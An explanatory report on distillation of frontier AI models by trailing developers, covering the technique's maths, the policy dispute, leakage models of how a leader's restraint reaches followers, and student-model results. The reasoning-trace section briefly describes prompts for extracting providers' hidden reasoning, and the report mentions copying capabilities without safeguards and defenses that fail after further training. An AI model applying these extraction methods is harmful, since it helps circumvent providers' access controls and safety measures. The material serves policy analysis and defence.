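# Distillation of Frontier AI Models by Trailing Developers

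## What distillation is and who uses it

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for more than a decade, mostly to make small, cheap versions of large, expensive models. It became a political matter because the companies with the most capable models sell access to them, and customers can train competing models on the answers they pay for. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies also acknowledge that distillation itself is a legitimate and useful technique.

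The dispute affects AI safety as well as trade. Out of caution, a leading developer may pause work on stronger models, keep one off the market, or make it refuse dangerous requests. If other developers can copy what the leader sells, some of that caution may achieve nothing. How much depends first on what a student model can learn from a teacher model.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which started from the observation that a classifier's output holds more information than its top answer. A network that sorts photographs gives every possible label a probability. It may give a picture of a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to "carrot". A student model trained on these probabilities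 learns which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't provide.

The network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each label $i$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 12, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the network gives BMW 99.97% and the other two share the remaining 0.03%, so a student could ignore them and still match the network almost exactly. At $T=4$ the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the student also has to learn that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

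To distil, the developer runs the same picture through both networks at the same high temperature and adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers inside the network that training sets, also called weights) to bring its probabilities $q_i$ closer to the teacher's $p_i$. The measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. Where the correct label $y$ is known, Hinton and colleagues found it better to add a second, more lightly weighted term that rewards the student for the right answer at temperature 1:

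$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \alpha \log q_y^{(1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the small weight on the true label, and the bracketed superscripts give the temperature. The corrections from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms from changing with the temperature. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

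"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, while a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way without regularisation, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave to each digit. In another run, the small network's training images included no 3s. With one offset in its output corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned about them from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

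A language model is also a classifier: it chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, so the same loss applies at every position in a text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied the loss this way to machine translation and called the method word-level distillation. This method needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

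### Learning from text alone

Customers of a leading closed model, which is available only through its provider's service, don't get those probabilities. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) and receives text. According to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), distillation is usually called white-box when the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and black-box when it has only the teacher's text. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 essay on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls distillation in the original sense impossible through an API. He prefers the term "synthetic data" for what developers do today.

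The two forms are closer than that suggests, and Kim and Rush supplied the link. Ideally the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole answers. For a prompt $x$ that means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. No computer can carry out that sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single answer, the best one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find, and pointed out that one could also draw answers from the teacher at random. A developer with $N$ prompts and one sampled answer to each then minimises

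$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log q(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer to prompt $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student pays a penalty that depends on how unlikely it found that token. If the student gave it a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is 4.6. Nothing in the formula requires any access to the teacher beyond its text.

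This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model to reproduce example answers, except that another model writes the examples. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for distilling proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The method worked well in Kim and Rush's German-to-English experiments, even though the single translation it kept carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Since random samples estimate the full loss, a follower could in principle recover some of the information the API doesn't return by asking the same question many times, though a new question will probably teach the student more than the hundredth answer to an old one.

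Chen and colleagues describe two other weaknesses of pure imitation. The student sees only good answers, so it doesn't learn which of its own tendencies to avoid. It also learns to continue the teacher's partial answers, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to a situation its training didn't cover. They therefore train the student on pairs of answers, with the teacher's marked as preferred and the student's own first attempt as rejected. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) instead gave the teacher the student's failed attempts at tasks in a web browser. The teacher found the first mistake and rewrote the steps from there on in the student's own style. Both methods work with text alone.

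### Four uses of a teacher

An example of a programming question is to write a function that takes a list of meetings with start and end times and returns the smallest number of rooms needed to hold them all.

The simplest use is to collect example answers. The follower sends a coding question, the teacher returns fifteen lines of code, and the follower saves the pair with many thousands of others for fine-tuning. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) names Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as open projects that acquired substantial capabilities this way from the outputs of proprietary models, and puts the price of a few thousand queries at tens of dollars. Serious efforts use much more data. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran to 20 billion tokens.

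A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, shows how to arrive at the code, which the code alone does not. For the meeting rooms, it might read: "The answer is the largest number of meetings under way at once. Sort the starts and ends and go through them in order. When one meeting ends at ten and another starts at ten, count the end first, or the function will return one room too many." A student trained on that passage practises the method as well as the result, and the same method works for allocating train platforms and hospital beds. Most providers hide the full traces of their reasoning models for this reason. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes ways to get around this, such as prompts that demand full working, or that give the model a draft chain of reasoning and ask for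 a critique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes another, in which the follower gives the model a finished answer and asks it to write out the reasoning that could have produced it.

A teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. For example, the student might write eight versions of the meeting-room function. The teacher scores each one against a rubric, such as whether it handles an empty list, runs fast on a million meetings, and would be easy for a colleague to maintain. The student then learns from its own attempts and the teacher's scores, so none of the teacher's code enters its training data.

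Observers disagree about how much it matters that developers can use frontier models as graders. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats this as one of four main methods and argues that judging a hard task, such as moving a whole codebase to another programming language, takes a very capable grader. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that model graders are messy, that nobody can afford the strongest models for the job, and that the known cases involved very few samples. The meeting-room question supports Lambert's view, because a dozen automatic tests would grade it for free. CNAS has a point about work without such tests, where a follower could buy a modest number of grades and use them to train its own cheap grader. Lambert suspects that the known samples may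 have been used in a similar way.

Finally, the teacher can write new exercises. If a developer asks for a hundred variations on the meeting-room problem, the teacher might produce versions with rooms of different sizes, meetings that can shift by half an hour, or meetings across time zones, each with tests that check a solution. The student then practises on them by reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that some followers sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest part of the data to get, especially those that come with a carefully designed practice environment.

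Real projects mix these uses. CNAS counts data cleaning as a separate method, in which the teacher removes duplicates and faulty reasoning from material the follower already has. Lambert thinks most distillation is this unglamorous kind. A rule against copying answers would cover the first use on this list, probably the second, and perhaps neither of the others.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

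All of these uses are routine when the teacher's owner consents. Anthropic writes that leading labs regularly distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds the technique widespread in the training of that year's frontier models, the most capable in existence. Some owners sell permission to distil their models. CNAS notes that OpenAI, for example, offers business customers tools for doing so. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* relays a report that Apple runs Google's Gemini in its own data centers and trains smaller models on Gemini's answers and chains of thought. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the resulting family of Apple models, distilled from unspecified versions of Gemini.

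Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another lawful route where the licence allows it. They also make the original method possible again, because anyone who runs the teacher can read its probabilities directly. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way would have broken the rules. If Moonshot had itself learned from American closed models without permission, as the US agencies allege, some of what those models' owners meant to withhold could reach third parties through a second, lawful step.

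Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. It uses the same technique as authorised distillation, and the individual requests are often the same too. Some other names for it are more loaded. The Frontier Model Forum refers to "adversarial distillation" by "malicious actors". CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so an American startup that broke the same terms would fall outside the definition. Anthropic calls it an "attack". In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, Lambert objects that this label will taint a technique on which academic and commercial research depends, though he agrees that some Chinese labs hack or jailbreak APIs and that the US should stop them.

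Distillation also differs from stealing a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model and can use it without any training. A distiller doesn't get the weights. It has to start from a model of its own and train it, which takes computing power and a large stock of well-chosen questions, and the result is an approximation that is best in the areas it asked about most. Companies protect weights with cybersecurity and programs against insider threats, but CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these defences because it uses the access that companies give their customers. American politicians have blurred the difference by calling the House bill on distillation the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

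### Who the followers are

A follower is a developer behind the frontier that can learn from a leader's outputs. Chinese labs get most of the attention, and the US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI and Alibaba. Followers can be large companies. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in China, but it is behind in models and in access to advanced chips. Size may still affect how much a follower depends on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the independent labs rely on it more than the big companies, which have plenty of data from their own products.

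The practice in China also reaches well beyond AI labs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. The food-delivery company Meituan worked with the same university to train a small model on plans that GPT-4o wrote.

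American developers also distill other companies' models. In April 2026 Elon Musk conceded in court that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Five months later NSA, CISA and FBI listed xAI's own model, Grok, among those that Chinese companies had distilled. Academics and open-model builders in the US used to worry a good deal about whether they were allowed to use API outputs. That worry faded in 2024, Lambert recalled in Interconnects, and no provider had taken action against any of the smaller builders.

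### Why commitments may not reach them

Podcast notes on radio.dk list two recent proposals for the leading labs to slow down: a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A voluntary pledge binds only the labs that sign it. An agreement among the leaders has the same limit, because its parties are the companies with something to hold back, and a lab half a year behind them has little reason to join and a commercial reason to stay out.

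Domestic law can bind a developer that has signed no agreement, but only within the state's reach. An American statute on how to train or release a model does not directly bind a company in Hangzhou, and a law that applies only above a certain size would also miss a university group in California. Beijing could impose its own rules, but so far it has tended to favour distillation. Chinese policy documents encourage it as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, though they do not tell companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne.

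Leading developers can still restrict access to their own services. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, but it reported that Chinese labs reached the model through proxy resellers, which sell access and hide who the user is.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint here means that a leader chooses to give something up for safety, and it can take three forms. A leader can pause, or stop developing more capable models for a time. It can withhold a finished model, keeping it in-house or limiting it to a few selected customers. Or it can safeguard a model, selling it to everyone after training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters, which costs some money and makes the model somewhat less useful.

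Distillation affects pauses, withheld models and safeguarded models differently, because a student model can learn only from a teacher model it can access. During a pause, the leader's existing models normally stay on sale, so followers can keep learning from them while the leader isn't advancing. Outsiders can't query a withheld model, so they can't distill it unless access leaks or the company later releases it. Anyone can buy access to a safeguarded model, which produces both capable answers and refusals. Only experiments can show whether a student learns both, but Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both warn that followers can copy the capabilities without the safeguards.

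## How a leader's restraint could leak to followers in theory

Climate economists study a similar problem called carbon leakage. When one country cuts its carbon emissions, cement and steel production may move to countries with laxer rules, raising emissions there. Economists measure leakage as the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. If a country cuts 100 million tonnes and other countries emit 30 million tonnes more because of it, leakage is 30%. If leakage exceeds 100%, the policy raises global emissions.

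The same ratio works for AI with capability in place of carbon:

$$L = \frac{\text{followers' capability with restraint} - \text{followers' capability without it}}{\text{leader's capability without restraint} - \text{leader's capability with it}}$$

The numerator counts only what followers gain because of the leader's restraint, and leaves out progress they would have made anyway.

The analogy has limits. Carbon emissions add up across sources, but the capabilities of separate models don't, and many dangers depend on the best model that anyone has, or the best one in careless hands. Postponing a tonne of emissions by a year does little for the climate, but a year's delay before criminals get a tool for writing cyberattacks may give defenders the time they need. A cement works abroad expands because its competitor at home has cut back, whereas a follower that distils learns from the leader's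 progress. The follower therefore loses a source of knowledge when the leader stops, so $L$ can be negative.

Restraint can still fail when $L$ is negative, because the follower may go on to pass the point where the leader stopped. A separate measure, frontier leakage, captures this. Suppose the leader would have advanced from $F_0$ to $F_1$ by some date but stays at $F_0$, and the best follower reaches $C$. The share of the intended reduction that has leaked is then

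$$\Lambda = \frac{\max(C - F_0,\, 0)}{F_1 - F_0}.$$

### A simple model of catching up

A small model shows how the two measures come apart. Its numbers are purely illustrative and don't estimate any real company's progress. Let $F$ be the capability of the best model the leader sells and $C$ that of the follower's model, on an index where the leader starts at 100. The follower's progress per year is

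$$\frac{dC}{dt} = h + k\,(F - C).$$

Here $h$ is what the follower gains from its own research, and $k$ is how fast it distils. The further behind the follower is, the more it can learn from the leader's answers. Once it catches up, the second term is zero.

If the leader improves by $g$ points a year, the gap settles at $G = (g-h)/k$, where the leader and follower improve at the same rate. With $g = 12$, $h = 6$ and $k = 1$, the gap is 6 points. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 94, which puts it six months behind, and half of its progress comes from distillation.

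Now suppose the leader stops at 100. The gap at first closes at 12 points a year, then more slowly, because the follower has less and less left to copy. It reaches zero after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{kG}{h}\right) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ years},$$

or about 8.3 months. If the leader had also cut off distillation on the day it stopped, the follower would have needed 12 months to cover the same 6 points. So distillation uses up the lead faster.

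After catching up, though, the follower grows only at its own 6 points a year. It ends the first year at 101.8, having gained 7.8 points instead of the 12 it would have gained if the leader had continued. The carbon-style ratio $L$ is therefore about −35%, because the pause has slowed the follower too. Frontier leakage is 15% after one year and 33% after two, and approaches $h/g$, or 50%, in the long run. If distillation were cut off, leakage would be zero after one year and 25% after two, but would approach the same 50%. Distillation gives the follower a head start of less than four months, worth 1.8 points, and the rest of the leakage comes from the follower's own research.

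*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same equation for a race between two countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Diffusion here means the general spread of algorithmic knowledge, so the results apply to distillation only by analogy. Gan proves that a leader who halts stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests, because diffusion fades as the follower gets closer. If $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, the lead lasts $(1+u)\ln(1+u)/u$ times its length in months. In the example above $u$ is 1, so a six-month lead lasts 8.3 months.

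Gan's main scenario has a six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months, which implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81% is only as reliable as those judgements. Gan also shows, without relying on these figures, that a leader that slows down without stopping never loses its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, the leader could halve its pace to 6 points a year and stay ahead, although the gap would shrink to about 2 points within a year.

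Nobody can tell from a six-month gap alone how much a follower copies. A follower that gained all 12 points a year from its own research would also stay six months behind. If the leader then stopped, this follower would catch up in six months and keep advancing at the same rate, and frontier leakage would approach 100%. A pause is therefore riskier for the leader when the follower is independent than when it depends on copying. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of the recent performance of Chinese models than many in Washington would like to believe, and that ending it would slow Chinese progress without stopping it. If that's right, distillation matters less to the US–China race than the political argument suggests, but an American pause would leak more.

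A shrinking gap doesn't prove copying either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that invest in several skills at once and finds that diminishing returns can make their performance converge. In the small model, this would be a fall in $g$, which narrows the gap whatever the value of $k$.

### Pausing, withholding and safeguarding compared

The table shows where the example stands after one year under each kind of restraint.

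| Leader's choice | Leader's best model | Best model the leader sells | Follower's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 112 | 112 | 106 |
| Pause | 100 | 100 | 101.8 |
| Withhold, but keep training | 112 | 100 | 101.8 |
| Sell with safeguards | 112 | 112, with safeguards | 106, perhaps without |

A pause and a decision to withhold new models look the same to the follower but are very different for the leader. Withholding extends the leader's lead to 10.2 points, and the lead then grows by 6 points a year. But the leader still runs whatever risks come with training the model and using it in-house. Withholding also only postpones some of the leakage. If the leader starts selling the 112-point model after a year, the follower's speed jumps to about 16 points a year and the gap shrinks back towards 6.

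Labs may have their own reasons to withhold models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many participants expected companies to keep models that greatly speed up AI research to themselves. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve interviews, and keeping capabilities from spreading came up in six. One participant said that releasing such a model "risks distillation".

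However, secrecy can undermine restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader's best plan is to go a certain distance past the threshold and then pause until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Firms that can hide their newest models for a while can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, which makes this mutual restraint harder to sustain. Withholding a model also gives rivals reason to suspect that the leader hasn't slowed down.

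Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. For capable adversaries, the routes include theft, their own research, resold access, foreign releases, and distillation of a model that the leader offers as a hosted service. In Commey's model, each route has a yearly success rate, and the rates add up. In the baseline, adversaries succeed at a combined rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. These inputs are assumptions, but they show how a restriction can delay defenders longer than adversaries. If distillation made up a third of the adversaries' rate, blocking it completely would lengthen their average wait to about 1.6 years.

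Giving defenders early access is a possible answer. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game model of release decisions, releasing to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated draws. The model assumes that the adversary stays one generation behind during the head start. Commey writes that this requires defenders to finish deploying their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's calculation leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, although a recipient that passed on the model's answers would give followers something to distil.

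Distillation does the most damage to safeguards. The leader keeps improving what it sells, so the follower stays six months behind and gains each new ability six months after release. If the student doesn't learn the teacher's refusals, a safeguard on any given ability delays unrestricted access to that ability by six months. Without distillation, the delay would be a year for today's abilities and two years for those released a year from now, and it would keep growing. The comparison with carbon also fits safeguards best, if we count dangerous help rather than capability. A user whom the leader's model refuses can take the same request to the follower, much as a cement buyer can turn to a foreign plant.

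Leakage above 100% is also possible. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high cuts the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%. But it raises the probability for the world as a whole from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when capability is already high and the follower can catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers the probability for the world to 29%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once either country reaches the final milestone. If both countries pause for 24 months, the probability is 7% with that assumption and 79% without it. The ranking of the policies is more interesting than the percentages, because it implies that the timing of a leader's slowdown can matter more than whether the leader slows down at all.

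### Where the model may be wrong

The comforting result that a dependent follower slows down when the leader stops assumes that the follower can't surpass the leader by copying it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats a common view that distillation puts a ceiling on the student's performance. The small mathematical model sets this ceiling exactly at the teacher's level. A lower ceiling would change little. If distillation could bring the follower only to within 2 points of the leader, and $k$ were 1.5 to keep the gap at 6 points, the follower would catch up in 9.5 months instead of 8.3.

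Distillation's effect above the ceiling matters more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning works better than either alone. Copied answers may therefore make the follower's own training more productive, so distillation could also raise $h$. If it raised $h$ from 6 to 8, the follower would catch up in 6.7 months, and long-run frontier leakage would be two-thirds instead of half.

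A student can surpass a teacher that has stopped improving, but how fast it improves afterwards probably depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation lets a follower get several times more out of its computing power. Many followers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so this wouldn't close the gap completely. They would still need their own practice environments and large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects distillation to help mainly with catching up, though a follower that has caught up is better placed to overtake later.

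The follower's own rate of progress isn't constant either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that as chips got cheaper and training methods improved, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The paper distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. Leaders benefit from the performance effect, so they normally stay ahead while their older capabilities spread. A leader that pauses gives up the performance effect, but the access effect continues to help the developers behind it.

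For a related process, Gan estimates that if two countries pause together while their computing power keeps growing, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions another reason $h$ might rise: economic research suggests that firms behind the leader may innovate more.

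An opposing effect is that followers also learn from leaders without distilling, by hiring their staff or by seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Some of what looks like a follower's own progress would therefore stop if the leader stopped. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

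Better defences would lower $k$, and the timing matters a lot. Halving $k$ well before a pause would give the gap time to widen to 12 points, and the follower would need 16.6 months to close it. If defences halved $k$ only on the day of the pause, the follower would need 9.7 months, barely more than the original 8.3. Gan finds a similarly modest gain from halving diffusion at a given gap, from 12 months to 14.9. A leader that expects to pause one day should therefore invest in defences early. However, it isn't clear that defences can halve $k$. Jiang found that those which alter a model's answers are generally insufficient, and Javaheri and colleagues report that some stop working after the student undergoes further reinforcement learning.

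### How copying changes the leader's incentives

So far the leader's choices have been fixed, but copying may change them. Developers spend heavily on a frontier model and need time to earn the money back. Jiang argues that if a follower can copy the model cheaply, the provider's investment is "effectively expropriated". Rivals can hurt the leader even if their models are not as good. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models limit what leaders can charge, and compares MiniMax M2.5 at $1.15 per million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that when Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, the IPO expert Jay Ritter expected investors to worry most about the effect on future profits.

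Lower returns should reduce investment in the frontier, which people who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome. But copying also means that a leader loses more by holding back alone. In the example, a leader that pauses has 8.3 months before someone else sells a model as good as its own, instead of the 12 it could have had without copying.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a shorter lead can reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

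Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, everyone knows it, and the leader picks safety $s$. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which gives it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability $s$, and the second team gets $s(1 - e)$. The two payoffs are equal when

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

so this is the most safety the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Halve the lead to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

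If distillation shortens leads, the model predicts that leaders will be less cautious. It probably overstates the danger from a follower that mostly copies, because such a follower can't finish first. It fits better where distillation helps companies with strong research of their own stay in contention. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests less caution, since a leader that pauses until its rival catches up will pause for less time if the rival catches up sooner. But restraint in that model doesn't depend on goodwill, because racing is in neither firm's interest when the shared risk is high enough.

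The main reply to the incentive argument is that leaders have prospered despite being copied. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that after DeepSeek released its cheap open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, use of both open and closed models grew and demand for computing power didn't fall. Silicon Continent, despite its doubts about prices, reports that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in one quarter. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that business customers are like car buyers who want the new car with all the latest technology and don't yet trust the cheaper Chinese one.

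The leaders' revenue growth is a good answer to the claim that copying will kill investment in frontier models, but a weaker answer to concerns about restraint. Their revenue grew while they kept releasing better models, and customers paid extra for the newest one. A leader that paused would soon be selling an older model while followers offered something similar for a fraction of the price.

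## What student models learn from a teacher's answers

How fast a trailing developer can catch up through distillation depends on what a student model learns from its teacher. Researchers have tested this since 2023 by training small models on the answers of large ones. The early students mostly learned to imitate their teachers' style. Students of later reasoning models became more capable, mainly in mathematics and programming.

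### Early students copied the style

In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then had the OpenAI model write more instructions and answer them. Stanford CRFM (2023), their research centre, reported that the data cost under $500 and the training, which took three hours on eight chips, cost under $100. In a blind comparison, the five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

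Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher, although it had appeared to match its teacher for $600. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which hasn't been the capital since 1974.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether student models trained on ChatGPT's answers really matched it. The students had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT conversations and answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

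The students had learned what a good answer looks like. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT was given the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in the students' confident answers.

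Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score on Natural Questions from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a trailing developer gains more from a better base model than from more imitation. They also warned that they had tried only plain imitation, and that a teacher might help more through reinforcement learning or better-chosen questions. Developers have since tried both. Teachers' answers have also changed since 2023, when ChatGPT's seldom showed much of the reasoning behind them.

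### What reasoning traces changed

The evidence shifted in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on these students. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition for strong school students, the smallest model scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace before answering. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

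DeepSeek also tested whether that student could have reached the same performance without a teacher. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
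| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem sixteen times and compares each score with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen attempts fail. A trace from R1 shows the student a line of reasoning it might never have produced. It also gives the student far more to learn from than a short answer does. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's full answers averaged 711.

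Traces are also cheap compared with the training that enables a model to write them. DeepSeek put the cost of creating its fine-tuning data at $10,000 and the cost of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at $202,000. Neither figure includes training the base model. A follower that buys traces avoids the cost of reinforcement learning but pays the provider's price for them.

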